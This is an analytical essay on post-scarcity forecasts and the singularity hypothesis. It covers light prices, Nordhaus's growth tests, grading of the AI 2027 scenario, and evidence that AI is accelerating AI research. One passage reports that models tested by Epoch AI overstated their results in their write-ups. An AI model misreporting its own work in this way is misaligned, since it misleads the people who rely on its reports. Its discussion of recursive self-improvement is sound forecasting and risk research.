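An hour's work came to buy about 500,000 times as much light. The amount doubled about every eight and a half years in the nine decades after 1900, and these doublings were more than half of the total. Official inflation statistics left out much of this fall in the price of light. If they have also left out similar improvements in other goods, living standards have risen by more than the usual figures show.

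Part of the gain in the table comes from higher wages, but Our World in Data's *Light at Night* shows that the inflation-adjusted price of light in Britain also fell about 16,000-fold. A million lumen-hours, roughly what a modern bulb gives off in five weeks, cost about £34,000 in the 1300s and £2.15 in 2023, in the money of 2000.

This fall is far greater than the thirteenfold one in the invented example, so cheaper labour cannot fully explain it. Engineers also found ways to get more light from the same energy. The average British light source produced 30 lumen-hours per kilowatt-hour in 1700 and 25,000 in 2000. Candles improved only from 28 to 80 between 1700 and 1900, and most of the overall gain came from switching first to gas and then to electricity.

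The history of light shows that new methods can greatly reduce the energy a good requires, so today's cost of energy and materials does not set a permanent minimum price. It is much weaker evidence that machines could take over the work behind most goods at once, because light is a single product and its price took centuries to fall.

### Ownership, speed and effort

The post-scarcity writers differ most over who would control the machines, how soon abundance would arrive and what people would do afterwards.

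| Writer | Control of the machines | Speed | Work that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keynes | No new system of ownership | Gradual, over a century | A few hours a day, widely shared |
| Bookchin | Local communities, without money or a state | Technology largely ready in 1965, but society must change | Crafts and the finishing of goods |
| Bastani | The public | Over the coming decades | Little that anyone has to do |
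| Amodei | Private companies, with higher taxes on the rich | Five to ten years after very capable AI | Projects that people choose for their own sake |
| Altman | Private companies, with wide access to AI | Gradual from year to year, enormous over decades | New activities that people invent |
| Musk | Private companies | Ten to twenty years | Optional |

The history of lighting gives some support to those who would keep private ownership. A programme on WFDD, an American public radio station, points out that Edison needed patents to protect his ideas and a company through which investors could share the risk of building a power plant. But owners can also use patents and large companies to keep prices high for products that are cheap to make, as Bastani fears.

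Amodei shares part of this concern. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, he notes that John D. Rockefeller's fortune was about 2 percent of American GDP. The same share today would be about $600 billion. Musk's wealth already exceeds that, and Amodei can imagine AI creating fortunes in the trillions. He worries that democracy could fail if the economy no longer needed most people's labour, because ordinary citizens would lose their economic leverage. He recommends progressive taxation, possibly aimed specifically at AI companies, but regards it as a way to buy time.

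The writers also mean different things by an end to work. Bookchin distinguished toil from work that people enjoy. He imagined a society that hid its machines underground, where people would collect their goods in baskets. He rejected it because he considered making things a vital part of human experience. He thought machines should cut the stones for a cathedral and leave the artistry to people. Amodei expects people to find meaning mostly in their relationships and in difficult projects, even if an AI could do the projects better. He finds it harder to say how people would earn a living.

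Keynes expected the transition to abundance to be difficult. He thought its pace would depend on controlling population, avoiding war, trusting science and continuing to save. He also viewed the age of leisure with "dread", and feared a general "nervous breakdown" as people gave up habits bred into them over countless generations. The rich of his day had already tried living without necessary work, and he thought most of them had failed badly.

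Bostrom takes up Keynes's question in *Deep Utopia* (2024). He supposes that humanity has come safely through the arrival of superintelligence and solved its main political problems, and asks what people would do next. He does not predict that this will happen, and much of his earlier book *Superintelligence* is about how the arrival could go disastrously wrong. In the world he supposes, technology might remove the need for many of the things people now do in their free time, as well as for jobs. A pill could replace exercise, and an AI system could choose a person's furniture or bring up a child better than the person could.

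## Whether the singularity hypothesis can be tested

Amodei and Musk expect abundance within about twenty years because they expect machines to improve very quickly. The general definition of the singularity that Thorstad uses, in which some quantity accelerates until it causes a break in history, has no deadline. A testable version needs a measurable quantity, a period in which something should happen, and a result that would count against it.

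### What each version rules out

| Version | Quantity | Time window | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Endless accelerating trend (Kurzweil) | Computing speed per dollar | Until 2045 | Doubling times lengthen for a decade or more |
| New growth mode (Hanson) | World economic output | About a century from 2000 | Output reaches a thousand times its 1820 level without a jump in growth |
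| Self-sustaining acceleration in AI | Speed of AI progress with outside inputs held fixed | The first few years after AI takes over AI research | Progress slows although AI does all the research |
| Finite-time singularity | Whatever the model describes | Up to the date in the model | The quantity falls far below the curve, or the date passes |
| Unpredictable horizon (strict version) | None | None | Nothing |

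Kurzweil's version has already done badly, since a thousand dollars bought only about a hundredth of the computing he had predicted for 2023. World output supports the hypothesis no better. Its growth rate has been roughly constant since about 1900, according to *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth*, the 2021 Coefficient Giving report in which Davidson defended extrapolations from history. Like Alexander, the report attributes this to the broken loop between people and ideas, which AI might restore. That explanation is reasonable, but it replaces the endless trend with a conditional forecast about AI, much like the third row of the table.

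Hanson's version will take a long time to check. Output has risen a little more than a hundredfold since 1820. At the present doubling time of about twenty years, it would not reach a thousand times its 1820 level until late this century.

Self-sustaining acceleration is easier to test in principle. If machines somewhat better than the best human researchers did all the research for several years and progress kept slowing, few people would still expect an intelligence explosion. In practice, AI companies add chips and staff every year, so researchers would have to estimate how much progress came from these additions.

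The population formula of 1960 placed a finite-time singularity in November 2026. That date passed with a little over eight billion people alive, which shows that such a prediction can be tested and fail. But the failure refutes only that particular curve. No observation could refute a prediction that a singularity will come eventually, if it gives no date or curve. The first two versions also become untestable without their deadlines.

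The strict horizon claim, that nobody can predict what lies beyond the singularity, is consistent with every possible future, so no outcome could refute it. Vinge paired it with a testable forecast that greater-than-human intelligence would arrive by 2030, but this concerns only the lead-up to the horizon.

### Why growth data cannot settle the matter

Rising growth rates do not imply a singularity, as Ord's example of monthly growth of 10, 20 and then 30 percent shows. If that pattern continues, capability after t months is roughly

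A = e^(0.05t²).

*A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (2025) proposes a statistical test that this example can fool. The test uses an elasticity p, the percentage by which progress speeds up when capability rises by 1 percent:

p = d log(dA/dt) / d log A.

In the economists' equation dA/dt = kA^r, p equals r, so growth leads to a singularity if p stays above 1. Researchers would estimate p from a moving window of recent data and test whether it exceeds 1. They would also check whether physical limits, such as memory and power, were about to slow growth.

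In Ord's example, p equals 1 + 10/t². It is above 1 in every month but falls steadily towards 1. A forecaster who measured p accurately and assumed it would stay the same would make the following predictions.

| Month of measurement | Elasticity p | Predicted date of the singularity |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1.28 | Month 12 |
| 12 | 1.07 | Month 24 |
| 24 | 1.02 | Month 48 |

The predicted date of the singularity is always as far in the future as the starting point is in the past, so it never arrives. It is also possible to rule out a singularity wrongly, because an elasticity below 1 today could rise later. Ord therefore holds that no finite run of data can confirm or exclude a singularity without strong assumptions about the curve's shape.

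He still treats an elasticity above 1 as some evidence for an explosion and one below 1 as some evidence against it. He also wants to know whether the elasticity is rising or falling. But when the elasticity is close to 1, existing measures of AI capability are much too rough to distinguish growth that fades from growth that explodes.

### Measures that can reach infinity

A poorly chosen measure can also show a singularity when nothing dramatic has happened. Suppose an AI system completes 90 percent of its tasks correctly and improves by two percentage points a year.

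| Year | Tasks completed correctly | Average number of tasks per mistake |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 10 |
| 1 | 92% | 12.5 |
| 2 | 94% | 16.7 |
| 3 | 96% | 25 |
| 4 | 98% | 50 |
| 5 | 100% | infinite |

The middle column rises in a straight line, while the last column is a perfect hyperbola with an elasticity of 2. The last column reaches infinity in year 5, but only because the system has become fully reliable at one kind of task. Ord thinks METR's measure of task length could reach infinity in the same way. However, the present test cannot measure tasks much longer than 16 hours, because its longest tasks take people that long.

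Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) rely on METR's measure of task length in their forecasts. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, they acknowledged that nobody knows what task length would let a company do without human programmers, or whether any finite length would be enough. They added two other indicators, AI companies' revenue and how much AI speeds up those companies' programmers.

Ord would monitor generation time, the time one round of self-improvement takes, because his theorem rules out a singularity unless that time shrinks towards zero fast enough. He suggests governments might require leading laboratories to report how long their rounds take, especially for pretraining and for reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. If rounds shortened from a year to six months and then to three, that would be a warning sign even if test scores were ambiguous. If they stopped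 getting shorter, a singularity would be much less likely, though progress might still be dangerously fast.

A laboratory can time its own work more easily than it can measure intelligence, but it is hard to decide where one generation of models ends. Lifland and Kokotajlo point out that developers now update their models so often that the phrase "finishes training" has become misleading. Regulators would need a definition that companies could not satisfy just by renaming their models.

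### Nordhaus's economic tests

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), Nordhaus looked for signs of a singularity across the American economy. He had circulated drafts since 2015, and the data in the 2017 draft end in 2014 or 2015, so the study is now best read as a record of the economy before the recent AI boom.

His model combines information technology capital, which improves quickly, with labour, which stands for everything that grows slowly. If firms can easily replace labour with this capital (an elasticity of substitution σ above 1), they rely on it more and more and growth speeds up. If σ is below 1, labour limits growth.

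When σ is above 1, capital's share of income approaches 100 percent, and the growth rate of output approaches

g = h + s·c·e^(ht),

where h is the yearly improvement in information capital, s is the share of output that people invest and c is a constant. The growth rate itself rises exponentially. Nordhaus calls this a singularity, but output remains finite at every date, so in Ord's terms it is super-exponential growth without a singularity.

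Nordhaus ran a simulation with σ at 1.25, a fixed labour force and capital that improved by 10 percent a year. Growth became explosive after about seventy years. Wages were also rising by 200 percent a year in year 80, even though nearly all income went to the owners of capital.

For practical purposes, he dated the singularity to the moment when economic growth passes 20 percent a year. His 2017 draft describes six tests of whether that moment was near.

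| What the hypothesis requires | What Nordhaus found | Result | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital can easily replace labour (σ above 1) | σ near 1, with too much uncertainty to say which side | Ambiguous | |
| Productivity growth is rising | Growth peaked in the 1950s and was about 1 percent a year from 2000 to 2014 | Failed | |
| Capital's share of income is rising | Up nearly half a percentage point a year since 2000 | Passed | About 2100, give or take 20 years |
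| Capital is growing faster and faster relative to output | The ratio was falling slowly | Failed | |
| Information capital is a rising share of all capital | Rising, mainly through software and other intellectual property | Passed | More than 100 years |
| Productivity is surging outside the computer industry, if statistics have hidden the gains inside it | No broad surge | Failed | |

He also examined consumer spending on 89 categories of goods and services, using records that go back to 1929. Overall growth would rise if people spent a growing share of their money on whatever was improving fastest. That share instead shrank slightly, which reduced growth by about 0.1 percentage points a year.

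The published version has a somewhat different list of tests. According to a forum summary, *[Link post] Are we approaching the singularity?*, it also includes the price of capital goods, which was falling only slowly outside computing, and wage growth, which was slowing. Based on economic evidence of this kind, one commenter thought a singularity by 2100 was less than 50 percent likely, but that there was still a meaningful chance of one soon.

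*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* summarises Nordhaus as placing 20 percent growth at least a hundred years away. That figure needs caution because it extends past trends in a straight line, while the hypothesis predicts that those trends will change. In his model with σ at 1.25, the ratio of capital's income to labour's rises by about 0.2 percent for every 1 percent rise in effective capital per worker. If effective capital grows by 13 percent a year, capital's share takes about 73 years to rise from 40 to 80 percent, the level at which growth takes off in his simulation. If it grows by 50 percent a year, this takes 22 years. The tests measured how fast capital was improving before 2015, so they provide little evidence on whether that rate would change.

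An economy could also fail Nordhaus's first test, the test of substitution, for years and still be heading for an explosion. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) describes a model in which machines learn from the data that the economy generates. Capital and labour complement each other at any given moment, so a statistician would find σ below 1. But as machines improve at one task after another, they can eventually replace labour so completely that output becomes infinite in finite time.

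### What recent economic figures can show

Productivity figures from 2025 are too erratic to confirm or refute an acceleration. In its first estimate for the third quarter, the US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported that output per hour in businesses outside farming had risen at an annual rate of 4.9 percent. Over the year to that quarter, it had risen by 1.9 percent, which is unremarkable by historical standards.

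Investment rose sooner. The economist Jason Furman calculated from official data that information-processing equipment and software, about 4 percent of American GDP, accounted for 92 percent of GDP growth in the first half of 2025. This resembles the rise in information capital that Nordhaus was looking for, whereas he had found that computers' share of the capital stock had recently been falling. But the figure measures spending on AI and other technology, not what the technology produced. It also overstates the boost to the American economy, because firms imported much of the equipment. As late as October 2026, Todd found no large effect of AI on GDP.

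A moderate acceleration in productivity growth could stay hidden for years. Suppose that yearly growth typically differs from its average by 1.5 percentage points, and that AI raises the average by one point. It would take about nine years of data for the rise to reach twice its standard error. *Equations of Motion for an Economy* (2026) arrives at a similar delay using a different model. According to the paper, electrification, computers and the internet all made capital cheaper without making each dollar of it more productive. Within about 13 years of large-scale use, the typical lifetime of capital equipment, official figures could show whether AI is the first exception.

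Growth of 20 percent a year would be obvious within a year, so national accounts could confirm an economic explosion soon after it began. They would give little warning of one, however, and even less of an explosion that took place inside a laboratory before its products had spread.

### How the AI 2027 scenario has fared

In April 2025, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month account of the near future with many numerical predictions. In their scenario, AI takes over programming early in 2027 and reaches superintelligence by the end of that year. They considered 2027 the single most likely year for AI with general human-level ability to arrive, but each thought it more likely than not that it would arrive later.

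In February 2026, two of the forecasters, Lifland and Kokotajlo, graded the predictions for 2025. They estimated that progress on the measurable items was running at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace. Averaging the fifteen predictions individually gives 75 percent, but they preferred to average by category because seven of the predictions concern computing power. They judged most of the qualitative descriptions accurate.

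| Item | Scenario | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test | 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
| Annualised revenue of the leading AI company | $18 billion in 2025 | About $20 billion |
| Leading company's value reaches $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leading company's advantage over its rivals | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |
| Largest training run | Substantial growth during 2025 | Probably little growth after February 2025 |

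*AI 2027 Tracker*, an independent count, reached a similar verdict in April 2026. It rated 27 of 53 predictions as confirmed, ahead of schedule or on track, four as behind, 13 as only beginning to show signs of coming true, and nine as not yet testable. Capabilities mostly arrived late, but some dangers arrived early. Anthropic reported that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of unknown software flaws by itself, about a year before an AI system in the scenario gained a similar ability.

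FutureSearch, a forecasting company, had expected research bottlenecks, commercial pressures and government intervention to delay superhuman programmers beyond the scenario's dates. A year later, one of its forecasters found many of the scenario's predictions "scarily close" to reality and was revising his own forecasts.

In the scenario, the leading company has $55 billion in annualised revenue at the end of 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic had reached a combined $100 billion by July, so at least one of them already had at least $50 billion. The forecasters also expected that by the end of the year AI would complete programming tasks that take people about three working weeks, with an 80 percent success rate, but METR's tasks are too short to check that prediction.

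Much of this scoring concerns revenue, valuations and data centres. A critic writing for Second Thoughts argued that the more important prediction was how much AI would speed up AI research, and that progress on this was only 17 percent of the predicted pace. Kokotajlo and Lifland answered that they had overestimated the speed-up at the start of the scenario, and that the increase since then had been close to what they expected. This is a fair explanation of the low score, but it also means that they misjudged a central quantity in their forecast. Lifland added that nobody can observe this speed-up directly, so any figure for it is an educated guess.

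By November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) had used METR's estimate of Anthropic's rate of progress to calculate, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, that AI was progressing at 1.7 times its historical rate. That put this part of the scenario five months ahead of schedule. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had put the chance of such a large effect below 4 percent. They now think AI systems able to replace a company's entire research staff will probably arrive in 2027.

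The result counts against the model, which gave a very low probability to an event that seems to have happened, but it supports the scenario's account of how AI research would accelerate. However, as another commenter at Second Thoughts observed, *AI 2027* combines a forecast of fairly ordinary progress until early 2027 with a forecast of an abrupt leap afterwards. Success with the first forecast does not establish the second.

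The critic had written that forecasts of an explosion and forecasts of slower change do not diverge until very advanced AI arrives. Lifland objected that this would make all earlier evidence useless, and the critic changed "do not diverge" to "do not diverge much". Both forecasts allow rapid gains in programming and revenue, for example. They differ more on whether AI can take over the parts of research that involve judgement, and on whether each gain brings the next one sooner.

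### The charge of faith

The philosopher Selmer Bringsjord and two colleagues made a more basic objection in a chapter of the 2012 book *Singularity Hypotheses*. They compared belief in the singularity with belief in miracles, since both concern momentous events that the believer has not seen and that are distant in time. They found neither a convincing argument from first principles nor adequate evidence, and concluded that believers were fideists, people who hold a belief on faith. They were criticizing the believers' reasons and did not claim that a singularity would never happen.

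El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, noted that sixty years had passed since Good's paper without any sustained self-improvement. But Good's main claim was about what an ultraintelligent machine would do, and nobody had built one.

El Louadi's measurements are also weaker than they look. One graph shows smooth progress with no sign of an explosion, but he derived its line from the growth of computing power and a known formula relating computing power to performance, so it would have been smooth whether or not AI had begun to improve itself. He also compares research spending, which rose from $52 billion to a projected $250 billion, with yearly gains on a knowledge test, which fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025. Those gains had to shrink as models approached the test's maximum score of 100 percent.

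Proponents can answer the charge that their view rests on faith by stating probabilities in advance and letting others grade them. A common method is the Brier score, the square of the difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. Suppose a believer gives some milestone a 30 percent chance by the end of 2027 and a sceptic gives it 2 percent.

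| Result | Believer's score | Sceptic's score | Effect on the odds between their views |
|---|---|---|---|
| The milestone arrives | 0.49 | 0.96 | 15 to 1 in the believer's favour |
| It does not arrive | 0.09 | 0.0004 | 1.4 to 1 in the sceptic's favour |

A believer therefore loses little credibility from any one failed forecast, which helps explain why the dispute has lasted so long. But if ten independent forecasts of this kind all failed, the odds would shift towards the sceptic by a factor of nearly 30.

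The *AI 2027* forecasters have acted more as if they were responding to evidence than defending a creed. They moved their expected dates later during 2025. In April 2026, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead moved them earlier again in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*. One reason they gave was that the length of programming tasks AI could complete was doubling about every four months, not every five and a half as they had previously estimated. Kokotajlo's median date for AI that could replace a company's programmers moved from late 2029 to mid-2028.

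Frequent revision makes forecasts harder to test, however, because a forecaster who always adjusts to the latest data will never be far wrong about next month. A fair test scores the older forecasts as well as the current ones. It also takes into account how likely the forecaster thought a scenario was. In a discussion of *My AI predictions for 2027*, a sceptic's list of dated forecasts, Lifland said that *AI 2027* had been roughly his 80th percentile for speed. He gave progress that fast only about a one-in-five chance, so a pace of 65 percent is close to what he should have expected.

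The sceptic's predictions can fail in the same way. One is that AI will still be unable to produce important scientific breakthroughs by the end of 2027, except by accident. That already looks doubtful, since AI solved a famous open problem in mathematics in September 2026.

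## Whether AI is now speeding up its own development

The forecast that AI could replace a company's whole research staff in 2027 relies on a measurement METR made at one company, Anthropic. Evidence from elsewhere suggests a smaller speedup, or no detectable one. Even a large speedup would not prove that an intelligence explosion had begun. Microscopes made biology much faster without making it accelerate forever, and AI could speed up AI research in the same limited way.

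### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

A METR team equivalent to about 2.5 full-time employees spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the team interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal records of test scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. METR published its findings on 5 November in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

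The main public evidence comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests so that researchers can compare models evaluated on different sets of tests. METR compared the yearly rise in scores since October 2025 with the yearly rise between March 2024 and October 2025.

| Analysis | New rate as a multiple of the old one |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 (95 percent interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
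| Other ways of analysing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgement | about 2, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

Anthropic's models improved at 1.9 times the old rate, gaining in one year what would once have taken almost two. METR offers two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. The scale may have understated Anthropic's earlier models, which would make the later rise look too steep, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

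METR guesses that AI causes most of the present acceleration, perhaps about 80 percent. If so, Anthropic would be progressing at about 1.2 times its old rate without the additional help from AI. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), a summary of the assessment, reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the change. METR thinks causes other than AI probably mattered more in late 2025.

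The estimate covers only well-specified tasks, which have clear instructions and checkable answers. Outsiders cannot see most of the reasoning behind it. Anthropic, which had the right to redact confidential information, removed a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying the details could help other developers. METR says much of this evidence had "multiple plausible interpretations". Outsiders can therefore scrutinise the benchmark trend fairly well, but the claim that AI caused it rests largely on METR's judgement.

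Anthropic's safety policy contains a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". The company crosses it when capabilities improve twice as fast as they did before AI contributed much to research, and when AI is a plausible cause. In its public risk report for August, Anthropic wrote that AI had made its research much faster but had not yet doubled its speed. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the confidential version, which METR read, was less certain. Its central estimate was a factor of just under two. Anthropic thought this more likely too high than too low, but also considered a factor above two plausible. METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models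 was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the threshold.

### Other causes of faster progress

The pace of progress at a laboratory can double without AI doing any of the research. The research group Epoch AI found that three of four measures of AI capability began to rise faster around the time developers introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. The fourth, a programming test that allows only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration.

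The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist suggests in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a page of comments begun in 2024, that the shift to reasoning models also explains Anthropic's speedup. OpenAI's scores started to rise about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's kept their old pace until late 2025, then roughly doubled it. If AI assistance had added a second acceleration to the first, one might expect some laboratory to be progressing at four times its original rate. But each company sped up only once, so Anthropic may have made reasoning training work on a large scale a year later than OpenAI did.

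METR accepts that other causes mattered in late 2025. Its claim about AI is meant to explain why progress is still fast a year later. But OpenAI's faster pace also lasted, so the fact that Anthropic's did does not show which explanation is right.

Anthropic also introduced Mythos, a family of larger models, during this period. A larger model can raise scores once without making later progress faster. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz accepts that the public models alone could support the explanation of a one-time jump, but he thinks the scores of Anthropic's unreleased models rule it out. In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), dprkay fitted new trend lines to METR's chart and found that a jump at Mythos, followed by progress at 1.63 times the old rate, matched the data quite well. That would still be a substantial acceleration, though smaller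 than METR's.

### Google DeepMind and two tests of research ability

Google DeepMind reported in October that it had seen no significant speed-up in its own progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). AI wrote most of its production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88 percent of code changes. The company's internal capabilities index had risen at a steady rate. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and organisational investment.

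A few weeks later, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of DeepMind's leaders, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains (*Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, The News International, 2026). The two statements can both be true. If ideas are becoming harder to find, AI may be doing a growing share of the research while total progress stays at its old pace. An executive's remark is also weaker evidence than an index. DeepMind's steady trend gives some support to nostalgebraist, because a general feedback loop should eventually appear at every leading company. However, DeepMind may also have fallen behind Anthropic in using AI for research.

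Two experiments tested whether AI can do the inventive part of AI research. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (7 October 2026), Epoch AI asked models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. After experiments costing thousands of dollars, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 percent, and both models overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better without fully solving the problem, but they already knew about the human method, so their results are weak evidence of whether AI can invent. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents two unpublished research questions. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had worked on the questions before them rejected both results.

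These tests are small, and models have improved since. Their results also do not contradict METR's, because a laboratory can speed up by having people choose the ideas and AI carry them out. But if AI remains poor at choosing ideas, the need for people to do it will limit the speed-up.

### The rate of public discoveries

If AI were speeding up research in general, people should be finding new results more often. Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush looked for this in METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (August 2026), which collects public records from computer security, mathematics and algorithm design.

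| Record | Earlier figure | 2026 figure |
|---|---|---|
| Security flaws in cURL, a data transfer program | 9 in 2025 | 36 by 24 June |
| Security flaws in OpenSSL, an encryption library | 6 in 2025 | 39 by 5 August |
| Security flaws in the Firefox browser | 210 in 2025 | 342 by 4 August |
| New papers in combinatorics, a branch of mathematics | 368 a month in 2025 | 743 in July |
| Strength of the chess program Stockfish on fixed hardware | about 50 Elo points a year since 2013 | no sign of acceleration |

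The acceleration was sharp in security and weaker in mathematics, where the number of papers is a poor measure of their value. AI has since solved a famous open problem, so the evidence from mathematics is stronger now than in August. In security, the count of flaws may exaggerate the change. Severe flaws increased less than minor ones, and the number that attackers were known to exploit grew much more slowly.

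Algorithms matter most for self-improvement, and none of the seven records in that field showed a clear acceleration. One record comes from a contest to train a small language model called nanoGPT as quickly as possible on fixed hardware. By August, AI had contributed five improvements, which made up a fairly small share of the total progress. In another contest, an AI system cut the record time for training an image classifier by about 23 percent, not an unusually large improvement for that contest.

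METR called this "somewhat of a puzzle", since AI had done well on individual optimisation problems. People may have spent much more money on using AI to look for security flaws. AI may also be better at some kinds of problem than others. Secrecy is the possible explanation that matters most for the singularity hypothesis. A laboratory that finds a better way to train models has good reason not to publish it. Anthropic had also limited how much its public model Claude Fable 5 would help with frontier AI development, so outsiders may be working with a weaker research assistant than Anthropic's staff have.

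### How strong the loop would have to be

Evidence of a faster pace cannot by itself show that AI progress would keep accelerating without more people or chips. For that, Cunningham and colleagues estimate the strength of the feedback loop, which is the product of the responses along it. In their September 2026 calibration, acceleration sustains itself if

(return to research) × (response of research to capability) × (response of capability to efficiency) > 1.

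The return to research compares how fast algorithms improve with how fast research effort grows. Cunningham and colleagues assume that algorithmic efficiency and research effort both triple every year, which makes the return 1. They measure capability in points on the Epoch index. Each time algorithms become about 2.7 times as efficient, capability rises by about 6.5 points. The remaining response therefore has to exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means each new point must raise research productivity by about 15 percent. Claude Opus 4.8 scored one point above Opus 4.7, so under this model Anthropic would have met the condition if switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 had made its research about 15 percent more productive.

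No one has measured that response directly. Cunningham and colleagues started from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher. In a survey that Anthropic published with Claude Mythos Preview, its engineers reported that AI had made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 percent per point, compounded.

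Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, and faster engineering raises research output by a smaller proportion. But they think the response has been rising, so an average over the whole period may hide a stronger recent effect. In a July note for METR, two of them called the calibration "very loose" and said they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

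The threshold depends heavily on how fast algorithms have been improving. The table keeps the other assumptions fixed and tries two higher estimates.

| Yearly improvement in algorithms | Return to research | Productivity gain needed per point |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 1.0 | 15 percent |
| 6-fold | 1.6 | 9 percent |
| 10-fold | 2.1 | 7 percent |

Ho and colleagues' *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) gives an estimate of sixfold, and a 2026 estimate by Anson Ho is as high as tenfold. The estimated 9 percent is about level with the threshold at sixfold and above it at tenfold.

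Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, has since given a reason to take the higher figures seriously. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (4 December 2026), he wrote that better algorithms accounted for most of the recent growth in capabilities. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, and outside estimates of the computing power used had typically been too high. If developers used less computing power than outsiders believed, better algorithms must explain more of the progress.

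Faster growth in research effort would push the threshold back up. If total research effort had been growing ninefold a year instead of threefold, every figure in the last column would double. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research computing devoted to internal AI coding had risen a hundredfold in six months. Kaplan also called computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, which fits the view that experiments could become a bottleneck.

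The calculation also represents capability as a single quantity, but the loop can continue even if only narrow capabilities improve, and not the broad ones that matter to the wider economy. METR's well-specified tasks mostly test narrow capabilities, so its estimate could be correct even if AI was improving no faster than before at work that is hard to score.

Within AI research, the gains may also be uneven enough to produce only a "growth spurt". Suppose that training a model involves two processes that use equal resources, and that AI makes one of them a hundred times more efficient. By Amdahl's law, total efficiency does not quite double. Some algorithms also have little room for improvement. If a piece of software already uses a chip at half its maximum efficiency, its speed can at most double. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most with improvements that are easy to check,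 such as running a finished model faster, and less with the basic design of models, which takes longer to test.

### Cotra's tenfold speed-up and Naam's weak loop

The day after METR published its assessment, Ajeya Cotra argued in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that a doubling of overall progress implies a much larger effect on researchers. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted evidence. Her argument has three steps.

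Progress depends on both training compute and algorithms. Training compute has not started to grow faster, so the whole acceleration must come from algorithms. If algorithms used to contribute a factor of six each year and training compute a factor of four, together they multiplied progress by 24. Doubling that pace means multiplying by 24² = 576 each year. Training compute still contributes a factor of four, so algorithms must contribute a factor of 144, which is about 2.8 times their previous growth rate on a logarithmic scale. Cotra uses a range of two to three times.

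Better algorithms require both labour and experiments. Cotra assumes the two matter equally, so the rate of discovery is proportional to √(labour × experiments). If the supply of experiments stays the same, discovering improvements two to three times as fast takes four to nine times as much labour.

Faster discovery also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so after several months researchers need still more help to maintain the higher pace. Cotra estimates that they would need to work roughly ten times as fast, as if they lived through ten days for every day that passes outside. This is more useful than having ten times as many colleagues. She stresses that the true figure could be much higher or lower.

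Other estimates of how much AI helps technical workers are mostly lower, though they measure different things.

| Estimate | What it measures | Multiple |
|---|---|---|
| METR's survey, May 2026 | Value of technical workers' output, by their own account | 1.4 to 2 |
| Kwa, July 2026 | Anthropic researchers' output, inferred from the amount of code | above 2 |
| Anthropic's survey, April 2026 | Engineers' productivity, by their own account | about 4 |
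| Cotra, November 2026 | Speed of Anthropic's researchers, inferred from overall progress | about 10 |
| Anthropic staff, informally | Help from internal models, by their own account | about 12 |

METR (2026) gave tentative reasons to doubt that the gains were as large as its survey respondents reported. Kwa (2026) started from Anthropic's statement that its staff were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. He assumed that the new code was as good and as concise as the old. Some of his colleagues at METR disagree with his conclusion. Cotra's figure closely matches the staff's own, but the match is less reassuring than it looks because people often overestimate how much AI helps them.

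Ramez Naam, a technology writer and novelist, had reached a very different conclusion on 27 September. In Naam (2026), *Where's the “intelligence explosion”?*, he uses the model from Cunningham and colleagues to estimate that the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. Their own figures of 9 and 15 percent leave a much smaller gap. With their other inputs, Naam's estimate would mean that the 16-point rise had made research only about 1.3 to 1.6 times as productive, close to the lower part of METR's survey.

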